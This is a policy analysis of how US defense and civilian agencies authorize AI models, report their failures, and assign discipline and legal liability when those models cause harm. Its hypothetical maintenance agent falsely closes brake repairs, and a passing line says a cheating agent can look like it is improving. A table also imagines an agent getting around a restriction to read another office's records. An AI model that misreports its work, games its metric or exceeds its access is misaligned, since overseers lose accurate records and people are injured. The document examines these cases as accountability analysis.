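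Even a strict system can produce lenient decisions if programs can shop among officials for approval. If each official has only a 20 percent chance of approving a poorly tested model, and they decide independently, a program that can try five of them has about a 67 percent chance of getting a signature. Few programs could try five, because each official covers particular missions or technologies, but a system that several services will use can fall under several officials. Carroll recommends publishing the officials' areas of authority together with their most important controls. Publishing only the areas of authority might make shopping easier, but including the controls would at least show where the requirements were weak.

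Carroll's method also probably detects delay more readily than laxity, because program managers have reason to complain about waiting a year for a signature and to keep quiet about getting a quick one on a thin package. Audits are better at finding laxity. Carroll notes that GAO and inspectors general have documented compliance failures, gaps in reciprocity and staff shortages at individual programs. For AI, they have mostly examined parts of the process other than authorization. For example, a November 2024 evaluation by the Department of Defense Inspector General covered the Chief Digital and AI Office's strategy, policy and buying, not the decisions of authorizing officials.

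The same official can be too cautious about some risks and not cautious enough about others. Someone trained in network security might delay a model for three months over a missing firewall diagram, then accept its untested behavior without question because the template has no field for it. Making that official more or less cautious in the usual way wouldn't solve this problem.

Congress has acted mainly on the first complaint. According to Carroll, section 1521 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires the department to set deadlines for authorizations, justify delays in writing and provide a way to appeal them. An official who wants another month of behavioral tests may therefore have to defend the request, which is fair if the official can name the failure the tests are meant to find. The act also requires reports to Congress twice a year on authorization decisions, denials and workforce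 qualifications. Those reports could supply the first real figures on how often officials deny authorization, though a count of denials won't show how many were warranted.

Officials can also refuse a model more easily before it is in use than after. Turning down a new tool disappoints a program office, but shutting off a model that thousands of people use every day draws complaints from their commanders. Officials who have doubts about a system that will be widely used have a strong reason to settle them during a pilot.

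### Corps commanders who sign for their own systems

The military normally keeps some separation between the person who wants a system and the person who judges its security. Carroll notes that the department deliberately places security authority under the chief information officer and buying authority under a different official, so that cost and schedule don't override security. An Army decision in July 2025 reduced that separation in the field.

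The Army's chief information officer appoints its authorizing officials, who are generals, senior civilian executives or people of equivalent rank, according to the U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025). The U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025) extended the role to commanders of corps, which are formations of several divisions, for networks that support a large campaign or deployed troops. The Army wanted to "bridge the gap between cybersecurity authorities and commanders".

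This arrangement has an advantage for behavioral risk because a corps commander knows what a wrong target mark or a late repair would do to an operation and will have to deal with the result. The commander can also refuse without worrying about a program manager's schedule. The arrangement gives people who think the mission owner should accept a model's errors most of what they want, and it requires only one signature.

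The disadvantage is that the commander may badly want the tool. If a corps is about to deploy and its staff have built plans around a new AI aid, nobody inside the corps is in a good position to insist on another test. The commander's designated representative is the main adviser on risk but cannot make the decision and may be a subordinate.

The Army requires a corps commander to complete training and bars the commander from delegating the decision or accepting risk outside the firewall that separates the corps's enclave from other networks. A separate network authorizing official approves the connection to the wider Army network. Under the Army's April 2025 guidance, a high or very high risk that remains despite efforts to reduce it goes to a council of three-star generals and their civilian equivalents for a recommendation.

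These limits work better against intruders than against errors. A firewall can stop a virus from spreading to the next corps, but it can't stop an officer from reading out a false report about enemy positions over the radio. The council sees only risks rated high. If an assessor rates the impact of a model's mistakes as moderate, the risk can't be rated high on NIST's scales, however many mistakes there are, so the council will never hear about them.

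### How reciprocity moves a judgment to a new use

An official can also sign based on another official's work. Carroll writes that program managers and contractors often wrongly assume that an existing ATO covers their own use of the same software. An authorization covers a combination of people, procedures and technology for a particular mission, so a different mission currently needs a new authorization.

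Reciprocity should let the second official reuse the first one's evidence. It often fails because, according to Carroll, documentation requirements differ, earlier packages are hard to find and interpret, and officials lack an incentive to rely on them. Many programs start over instead. Intelligence data adds another obstacle because a system that holds the most sensitive kind also needs authorization from an intelligence official, and section 1521's deadlines don't apply to that official.

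The Department of War's August 2026 software instruction is meant to change this. It directs that authorizing officials "will accept this standard evidence to grant reciprocity", meaning machine-readable evidence such as bills of materials, security scans and data on how well a platform is running. The evidence must also list known weaknesses and residual risks. Reusing such evidence makes sense for software components, but a model's error rate depends on the task.

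Suppose an air depot wants to use the logistics office's summarizing assistant, and its official reuses the existing package. In the logistics office, 2 percent of summaries had a serious flaw and staff caught 80 percent of those, so 4 in every 1,000 summaries got through with a serious flaw. The air depot's reports are longer and more technical, so 5 percent of summaries have a serious flaw, and busy mechanics catch only half of those. As a result, 25 in every 1,000 get through, about six times as many. The model and the security scans are the same at both sites, and the package is still accurate for the logistics office.

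The conditions on the first authorization may also get lost. The logistics office's official barred the assistant from work on equipment whose failure could injure someone, and rated the impact as moderate for that reason. If the air depot's official copies the rating but not the condition, a rating based on the harm from late payments will be applied to work on aircraft parts. A third office could then rely on the air depot's authorization and never see the original condition.

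Carroll proposes making reciprocity nearly automatic for defined classes of systems that meet critical controls. One valid ATO would permit use throughout a military service, except in listed cases such as nuclear command and control, and continuous automated attacks would test the system's security. This could work for security, but to cover behavior, the classes would have to specify the task as well as the technology, since the same assistant may be harmless in a finance office and dangerous in a hangar.

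A receiving office can check with little effort whether an error rate applies to its own work. The air depot could run 300 of its own reports through the assistant and compare the summaries with the reports by hand. At ten minutes each, this would take one employee a little over a week. The test would find 11 or more flaws only about one time in 25 if the true rate were 2 percent, but nearly nine times in ten if it were 5 percent. The second official could therefore accept the existing security evidence and ask only for this test and a count of the flaws the mechanics catch.

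Approvals reach other offices more easily than refusals do. Carroll found that officials can't search one another's repositories and may not know that a reusable assessment exists. For the same reason, an official may not know that a colleague has already turned the system down, or why. The official could ask every program to list any earlier refusals of its system, with the reasons.

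## Who answers when an authorized model misbehaves

Suppose the depot's official authorized the maintenance agent without barring it from brake work. The agent closes a request to fix an Army truck's brakes, although nobody has touched them. A week later the brakes fail on a public road, and the truck hits a car. The crash injures the soldier driving the truck and the civilian driving the car. A mechanic finds the false closure in the records.

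The depot now has to decide whether to stop the agent and whom to tell. Others will decide whether anyone deserves punishment and whether the two injured people can get compensation.

### Stopping the agent

The depot can switch the agent off the same afternoon, but that doesn't settle the authorization. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) describes the purpose of the Authorize step as to "provide accountability" by having a senior official judge the risk. It sets no number of failures that would require the official to judge again. The full framework lists events that can prompt a new authorization, such as new information about risk, a rise in the deficiencies that monitoring finds, or results beyond a threshold the agency has set. A crash caused by a false closure is new information about risk, but the official still decides whether it warrants a new decision.

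The official could rescind the authorization if the agent's owner had broken one of its terms. But if the terms cover only passwords and patches, the agent's misbehavior doesn't break them. The logistics office can act more easily because its authorization requires suspending the summarizing assistant if a monthly check finds six flawed summaries, regardless of the cause.

Withdrawing the authorization also does not fix earlier failures. If the agent has closed 200 requests a week for 40 weeks, and one in 40 closures is false, about 200 repairs recorded as done are still waiting. The depot has to find those before it debates whether to restart the agent with brakes excluded.

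By the time an agent misbehaves, the official who authorized it may have moved to another job. Under NIST's process, the new authorizing official reviews the authorization package and, if willing to accept the documented risk, signs a new decision, which makes them responsible for the agent.

The developer might also find the fault first, but it may not be able to switch the agent off, because the White House wants agencies to deny companies the power to disable AI that the military depends on. The developer could still warn the depot and offer a corrected version, but the government would decide whether to stop using the agent. That makes sense for a system troops are using in combat, but it also means that a warning won't help if it goes to a contracting office that doesn't forward it.

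### Whether anyone has to report the failure

Federal security law defines an incident in two ways in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*. The first, which resembles a break-in, is an occurrence that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". The second is an actual or imminent violation of the law or of an agency's rules on security and acceptable use.

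A harmful output can therefore be an incident without an intrusion, but many harmful outputs are not incidents. The agent had permission to close requests, so whether the false closure meets the first definition depends on the disputed question of whether a permitted change to a record can be improper. The second definition is easier to meet. If the depot's acceptable-use policy forbids closing a request without a mechanic's confirmation, the false closure violates it, and the definition doesn't require the violator to be a person. An agency can probably make a behavioral failure reportable by writing a policy that the failure would violate.

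The White House's NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" more broadly, as preparing for, detecting, analyzing, remedying and recovering from performance degradation or data loss in AI systems, whether intentional or not. The definition covers "technical malfunctions" as well as attacks. The public text never uses the term again, so the definition gives nobody a duty to report anything. The governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered for national security systems must contain reporting requirements and could use the definition.

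"Degradation" also implies a fall from some earlier level. A model that has invented figures since its first day has not degraded, and an agent that cheats may seem to improve, because the backlog shrinks. The two definitions would treat some of the failures in this reference roughly as follows:

| Failure | Incident under federal security law? | Covered by NSPM-11's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst uses a model to look up a former spouse | Yes, as a violation of acceptable-use policy | Probably not, since the model worked normally |
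| An agent gets around a restriction and reads another office's records | Yes | Arguably, as a malfunction |
| An agent closes requests without repairs | Yes if a policy forbids it; otherwise arguable | Arguably, as a malfunction |
| A model puts an invented figure in a report to Congress | Probably not | Only if it counts as a malfunction |
| A new version makes twice as many errors as the old one | Probably not | Yes |

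Agencies must tell Congress about an incident only if it is major. *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), a memorandum from the then director of OMB, defines a major incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Agencies must always classify unauthorized access to the personal information of 100,000 or more people as a major incident. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. A White House list of OMB memoranda through June 24, 2026, shows no later guidance of this kind.

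Once an agency determines that an incident is major, it has one hour to tell OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defense of civilian networks. The hour starts at that determination, even if someone noticed the problem earlier. The agency must tell Congress and its own inspector general within seven days.

Under Young's memorandum, agencies must report an event to CISA if they have investigated it for 72 hours without establishing its cause or whether it is malicious. Strange behavior by an AI agent could easily meet that test, since the agent's owner may be unable to explain it even after a month. In its follow-up report to Congress, the agency must also summarize the risk assessments it conducted on the system before the incident, so Congress would learn what the authorizing official knew, or could have known, when signing.

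One truck crash probably isn't a major incident, but the same fault at fifty depots might be. The depot could report the false closure voluntarily, because Young lets agencies tell Congress about lesser incidents. If it doesn't, the failure may be recorded only in a maintenance log. Outsiders sometimes learn of a failure only because the developer discloses it, as Anthropic did with the false police tip in its October 2026 report.

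### Discipline and official inquiries

An agency can reprimand, suspend, demote or remove a civilian employee for misconduct or poor performance, and most employees can appeal the more serious penalties. A military officer can also lose a command or face a charge of dereliction of duty, which covers negligence as well as deliberate neglect. None of these penalties follows automatically from a bad outcome. An official who read honest test results, had the authority to accept the risk and set sensible conditions has done the job, even if the truck later crashed. An official who signed a package without reading it is in a much worse position, and so is a program manager who left the false closures out of it.

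Military inquiries into wrongful strikes show how responsibility gets divided when equipment and people both fail. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command's investigators attributed the attack to human errors compounded by equipment failures. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges because the investigators found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Investigators of a strike on a target that a model had wrongly identified would probably also look at the crew, their commanders, and the staff who passed on the target. They might not examine the role of an authorizing official who had accepted the model months earlier in another command.

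Inspectors general can investigate more widely, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency head. They can recommend discipline but can't impose it. Congressional committees can call officials to testify in public, which is often the consequence senior officials fear most.

In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's personnel records, reported that 11 of the 21 OPM systems due for authorization that year were running without valid authorization. The inspector general recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down. OPM kept them running, and in April 2015 its chief information officer extended every expired authorization at once instead of having each system assessed. That June and July, OPM disclosed that intruders had taken the personnel records of about 4.2 million people and the background-investigation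 records of 21.5 million.

Katherine Archuleta, the director, told Congress that she had decided to keep the systems running, and she resigned in July. The chief information officer, Donna Seymour, retired the following February, shortly before she was due to appear at a House hearing. Employees sued over the theft of their data, and the government and a contractor agreed in 2022 to a $63 million settlement.

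A valid signature on each system would not have stopped intruders who had a contractor's stolen credentials. But the inspector general had identified the missing authorizations in a warning, so Congress had a simple question to ask the director. Nobody lost a job over the unauthorized systems in the seven months after the warning. The consequences came only after the theft, and they fell on the head of the agency and its chief information officer, while the officials responsible for the individual systems attracted little public attention.

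### Suing the government

The injured civilian would start with the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), the 1946 law that lets people sue the United States for many kinds of wrongful injury. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) explains that before this law, the victim of a careless federal employee had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill. The law also shields employees from personal liability for acts within the scope of their jobs, so the civilian can't sue the authorizing official. The Treasury paid about $525 million in FTCA claims in fiscal year 2022. Congress created a standing fund to pay judgments and settlements, so even a large award may cost the official's own office nothing.

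The government is liable only for a negligent or wrongful act or omission by one of its employees. The maintenance agent isn't an employee, so its false closure alone doesn't make the government liable. The civilian has to find a person who was careless, such as the official who let the agent handle brakes, the mechanic who skipped an inspection, or the soldier who didn't check the brakes before driving.

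That choice matters because of the discretionary-function exception. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), courts apply a two-part test:

1. Did the employee's conduct involve an element of judgment or choice?
2. Did policy considerations influence that judgment?

If both answers are yes, the suit fails "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". According to another Congressional Research Service summary, Congress wanted to keep judges from "second-guessing" decisions based on social, economic and political policy. Courts have since applied the exception to decisions as minor as where a postal official puts a mailbox.

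The decision to authorize the agent fits the exception well, because the official had a choice and weighed the risk of false closures against a repair backlog and a staff shortage. Even a poor decision of that kind would probably be immune. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee has no discretion when a statute, regulation or policy prescribes a specific course of action. If the authorization required a mechanic to inspect every closed brake request and the mechanic didn't, the exception wouldn't cover that failure and the suit could go ahead. The civilian would have to persuade a court that a condition in an authorization counts as such a policy, which is plausible but not certain.

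A carefully written risk acceptance can help either side in court. A clear record of how the official weighed the risk helps the government by showing a policy judgment, but a precise condition helps the injured person if staff ignored it. A cautious agency lawyer might therefore prefer vague conditions, even though the official needs exact ones to control the agent.

A recent case about a GPS device resembles the problem of model error. In 2017 FBI agents with a warrant for a house near Atlanta followed the device to the wrong address, broke down the door, set off a flash-bang grenade and held a family at gunpoint. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025), an appeals court had dismissed the family's negligence claims because the agents used discretion in preparing for the raid. The Supreme Court revived the suit on other grounds and told the lower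 court to reconsider whether the exception for discretionary decisions applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, doubted that Congress meant to protect choices like those. If that view prevails, the government could be liable more often for an employee who acts on a model's wrong address or false repair record without making an easy check than for the official who approved the model.

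The soldier can't sue the government, because the *Feres* doctrine bars members of the military from bringing FTCA suits for injuries "incident to service" (Burrows, 2007, *Federal Tort Claims Act*). Separately, the combatant-activities exception bars claims that arise from the military's combatant activities in time of war, and another exception bars claims that arise in a foreign country. The family of a truck driver killed abroad because the targeting aid misclassified the truck as a launcher would face both exceptions.

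Some people harmed by a model want a decision reversed more than they want damages. A claimant whose benefits the fraud model suspended can appeal within the agency and may then be able to ask a court to set the decision aside. NSPM-11 won't help a claimant get a reversal or damages. Its accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable within the government, but the White House specifies that the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the United States or its officials.

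### Suing the developer

The soldier might sue the company that made the model, and a ruling from April 2026 makes that easier. Military contractors have relied since 1988 on *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and the pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks a state-law claim over a design defect in military equipment if three things are true:

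1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of the dangers the specifications entailed.

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court majority stressed how limited this defense is. In 2016, a worker employed by a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, built a suicide bomb on an American base in Afghanistan. The explosion killed five people and badly injured Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who confronted the bomber. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the worker as its contract required. The Court voted 6–3 to let Hencely's suit continue because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct at issue. It also refused to extend the combatant-activities exception to everything a contractor does in a war zone under military command.

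The majority repeated that the *Boyle* defense generally doesn't apply when the government buys a standard product. In *Boyle*'s example, the government specifies how much cooling an air conditioner must provide but not how to build it, so the manufacturer can satisfy the contract and still owe a duty of care under state law. A depot that buys a commercial language model and asks for 98 percent accuracy has done much the same thing, and the developer would have trouble arguing that the government had specified the flaw that led to a false closure.

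The result could change if the agency ordered the behavior. Suppose the depot's contract told the developer to remove the agent's usual request for human confirmation before it closes a repair. The developer complied but warned in writing that false closures would become harder to catch. All three parts of the test would then favor the developer. The third part at least gives developers a reason to put warnings in writing, and an authorizing official should insist on seeing all of them.

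Applying these doctrines to AI involves some guesswork because *Boyle* concerned equipment, *Hencely* concerned services, and a model that a company hosts and keeps updating has features of both. The soldier would still have to prove negligence or a defect under state law.

The dissenters in *Hencely* predicted that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for letting the bomber onto the base, which could expose sensitive documents and require commanders to testify. For an AI developer, the authorization in which a government official accepted the risk would be an even more obvious document to request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), Congress could respond by protecting contractors, as it did for atomic weapons testing, or by narrowing their defenses further. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors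 Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were poised to reconsider their pricing and approach to risk.

### What "any lawful use" changes

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Terms like this are at the center of its dispute with Anthropic. Supporters can reasonably argue that elected leaders and commanders should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a vendor's rules shouldn't override them. But if only the government may decide what a model is used for, the government is also responsible for choosing a bad use.

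Suppose a developer sells a model for summarizing documents under a contract that forbids targeting. A unit that uses the model for targeting breaks the agreement, and the developer may notice and object. If the contract instead permits "any lawful use," the developer has no contractual ground to object to lawful targeting. Many unsuitable uses are lawful, including letting an untested agent handle brakes. Under such a contract, the authorizing official and the mission owner are the only people whose job is to ask whether the model suits the task.

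A term that permits any lawful use of a model shifts less responsibility for defects than for decisions about use. It doesn't specify how the developer must build the model, so under the reasoning in *Hencely* it shouldn't by itself give the developer a *Boyle* defense. But if someone sues over a decision to use the model in a particular operation, the developer can argue that the military made that decision. The government may be immune from suit over the same decision, so an injured person could lose against both, even if everyone agrees that the model was the wrong tool.

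In NSPM-11, the White House directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the directive as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. A company worried about its contract might become slower to give safety warnings, even though a warning doesn't limit use. Agencies could reduce that worry by stating in the contract that safety warnings will never count against the company.

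### Three AI failures in civilian agencies

News reports, not incident reports, revealed three of the better-known failures of government AI tools. Agencies don't normally publish authorization packages, and no public record shows which official accepted the risk of wrong outputs in any of the three cases.

In June 2025, the Food and Drug Administration launched Elsa, an assistant that helps staff read and summarize documents. The next month, CNN reported that employees had seen it cite studies that didn't exist and misrepresent real ones. Commissioner Marty Makary, who had pushed for a quick rollout and was its public face, told CNN that he hadn't heard those concerns and that staff didn't have to use the tool. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could invent things. The agency kept Elsa, and employees had to catch its errors themselves.

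Sahil Lavingia, an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a tool to find contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to cancel. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes gave a made-up value for it. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The VA had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. Officials said staff had reviewed the decisions, and Lavingia said nobody should simply run the code and follow its output. The government had dismissed Lavingia in May, but Lavingia said the dismissal followed an interview with a reporter and was unrelated to the errors.

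Immigration and Customs Enforcement used an AI tool to sort recruits during a hiring surge in 2025. Recruits with police experience were supposed to take a short online course, and the rest were supposed to take a longer one at an academy. NBC News reported in January 2026, citing two law enforcement officials, that the tool had treated the word "officer" on a résumé as evidence of police experience, so a compliance officer could be placed in the short course. Some recruits reached field offices without the right training. The agency found the mistake after more than a month, began checking résumés by hand and brought recruits back for further training. The public account does not identify anyone who approved the tool.

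None of these failures required an intruder, and it would be hard to classify any of them as an incident under the first definition. A test on a few dozen old contracts or résumés would probably have exposed the second and third. Each led to a correction, a denial or a reminder to check the output, and the reporting describes no penalty for approving a tool that didn't work well enough. Three cases that reporters happened to uncover can't show how often agencies discipline people privately.

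### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

Reporting on the 2026 campaign against Iran establishes how much the military used AI but not who would answer for a mistake. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Washington Post for the number of first-day targets, which Central Command generated with Claude, and Pentagon data reported by Breaking Defense for the total number of strikes. The campaign's pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures don't show whether the model caused any wrongful strikes.

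Finding out would require a record of which marks came from the model, what the analysts changed and what the commander saw. Kane and Chaudhry add that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assuring that AI is reliable and provides no money for the work. The chain of command is still responsible for the strikes themselves, but it is much harder to determine who is responsible for having relied on the system.

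### Whether a named signer deters carelessness

Defenders of the signature argue that people take more care when their own name is on a decision. This is plausible, and OPM's experience gives it some support, since the agency let its systems drift for months when valid signatures were missing. But deterrence depends on the official expecting a failure to be discovered and traced to the record. The reporting rules make that fairly likely for an intrusion, but often not for a false answer or a false closure. The official also can't be sued personally, and the office may not have to pay.

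An official's signature accepting a model's risk gives others less legal protection than critics suggest. Critics argue that it protects everyone except the signer, because the developer, the assessor and the mission owner can all point to the official who accepted the risk. This leaves the official close to a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a system they had little control over. But a general acceptance of risk doesn't give the maker of an off-the-shelf model the government contractor defense from *Boyle*, and it doesn't excuse a mechanic who ignored a required inspection. It helps the government most, because the government can use it to show that the decision to run the model was a policy judgment.

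The official's signature is more likely to shield others from blame in an administrative inquiry, where investigators with little time may stop at the first name they find. That is more likely if the file on the maintenance agent contains only a signature. A better record would show that the developer had warned about false closures, that the assessor had tested 300 requests but none involving brakes, and that the depot's commander had asked for brakes to be included anyway. The official would still have to explain signing, but the commander would also have to explain asking for brakes to be included, and the assessor would have to explain leaving them out of the tests.

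The critics currently have the stronger argument on behavioral risk, mainly because so few failures have to be reported outside the office where they happen. An authorizing official can change that for a single system by requiring its owner to report every harmful output above a stated severity to both the official and the inspector general, whether or not it meets the legal definition of an incident. For the maintenance agent, the first false closure on a set of brakes would have to be reported, even if a mechanic caught it before the truck left the depot.
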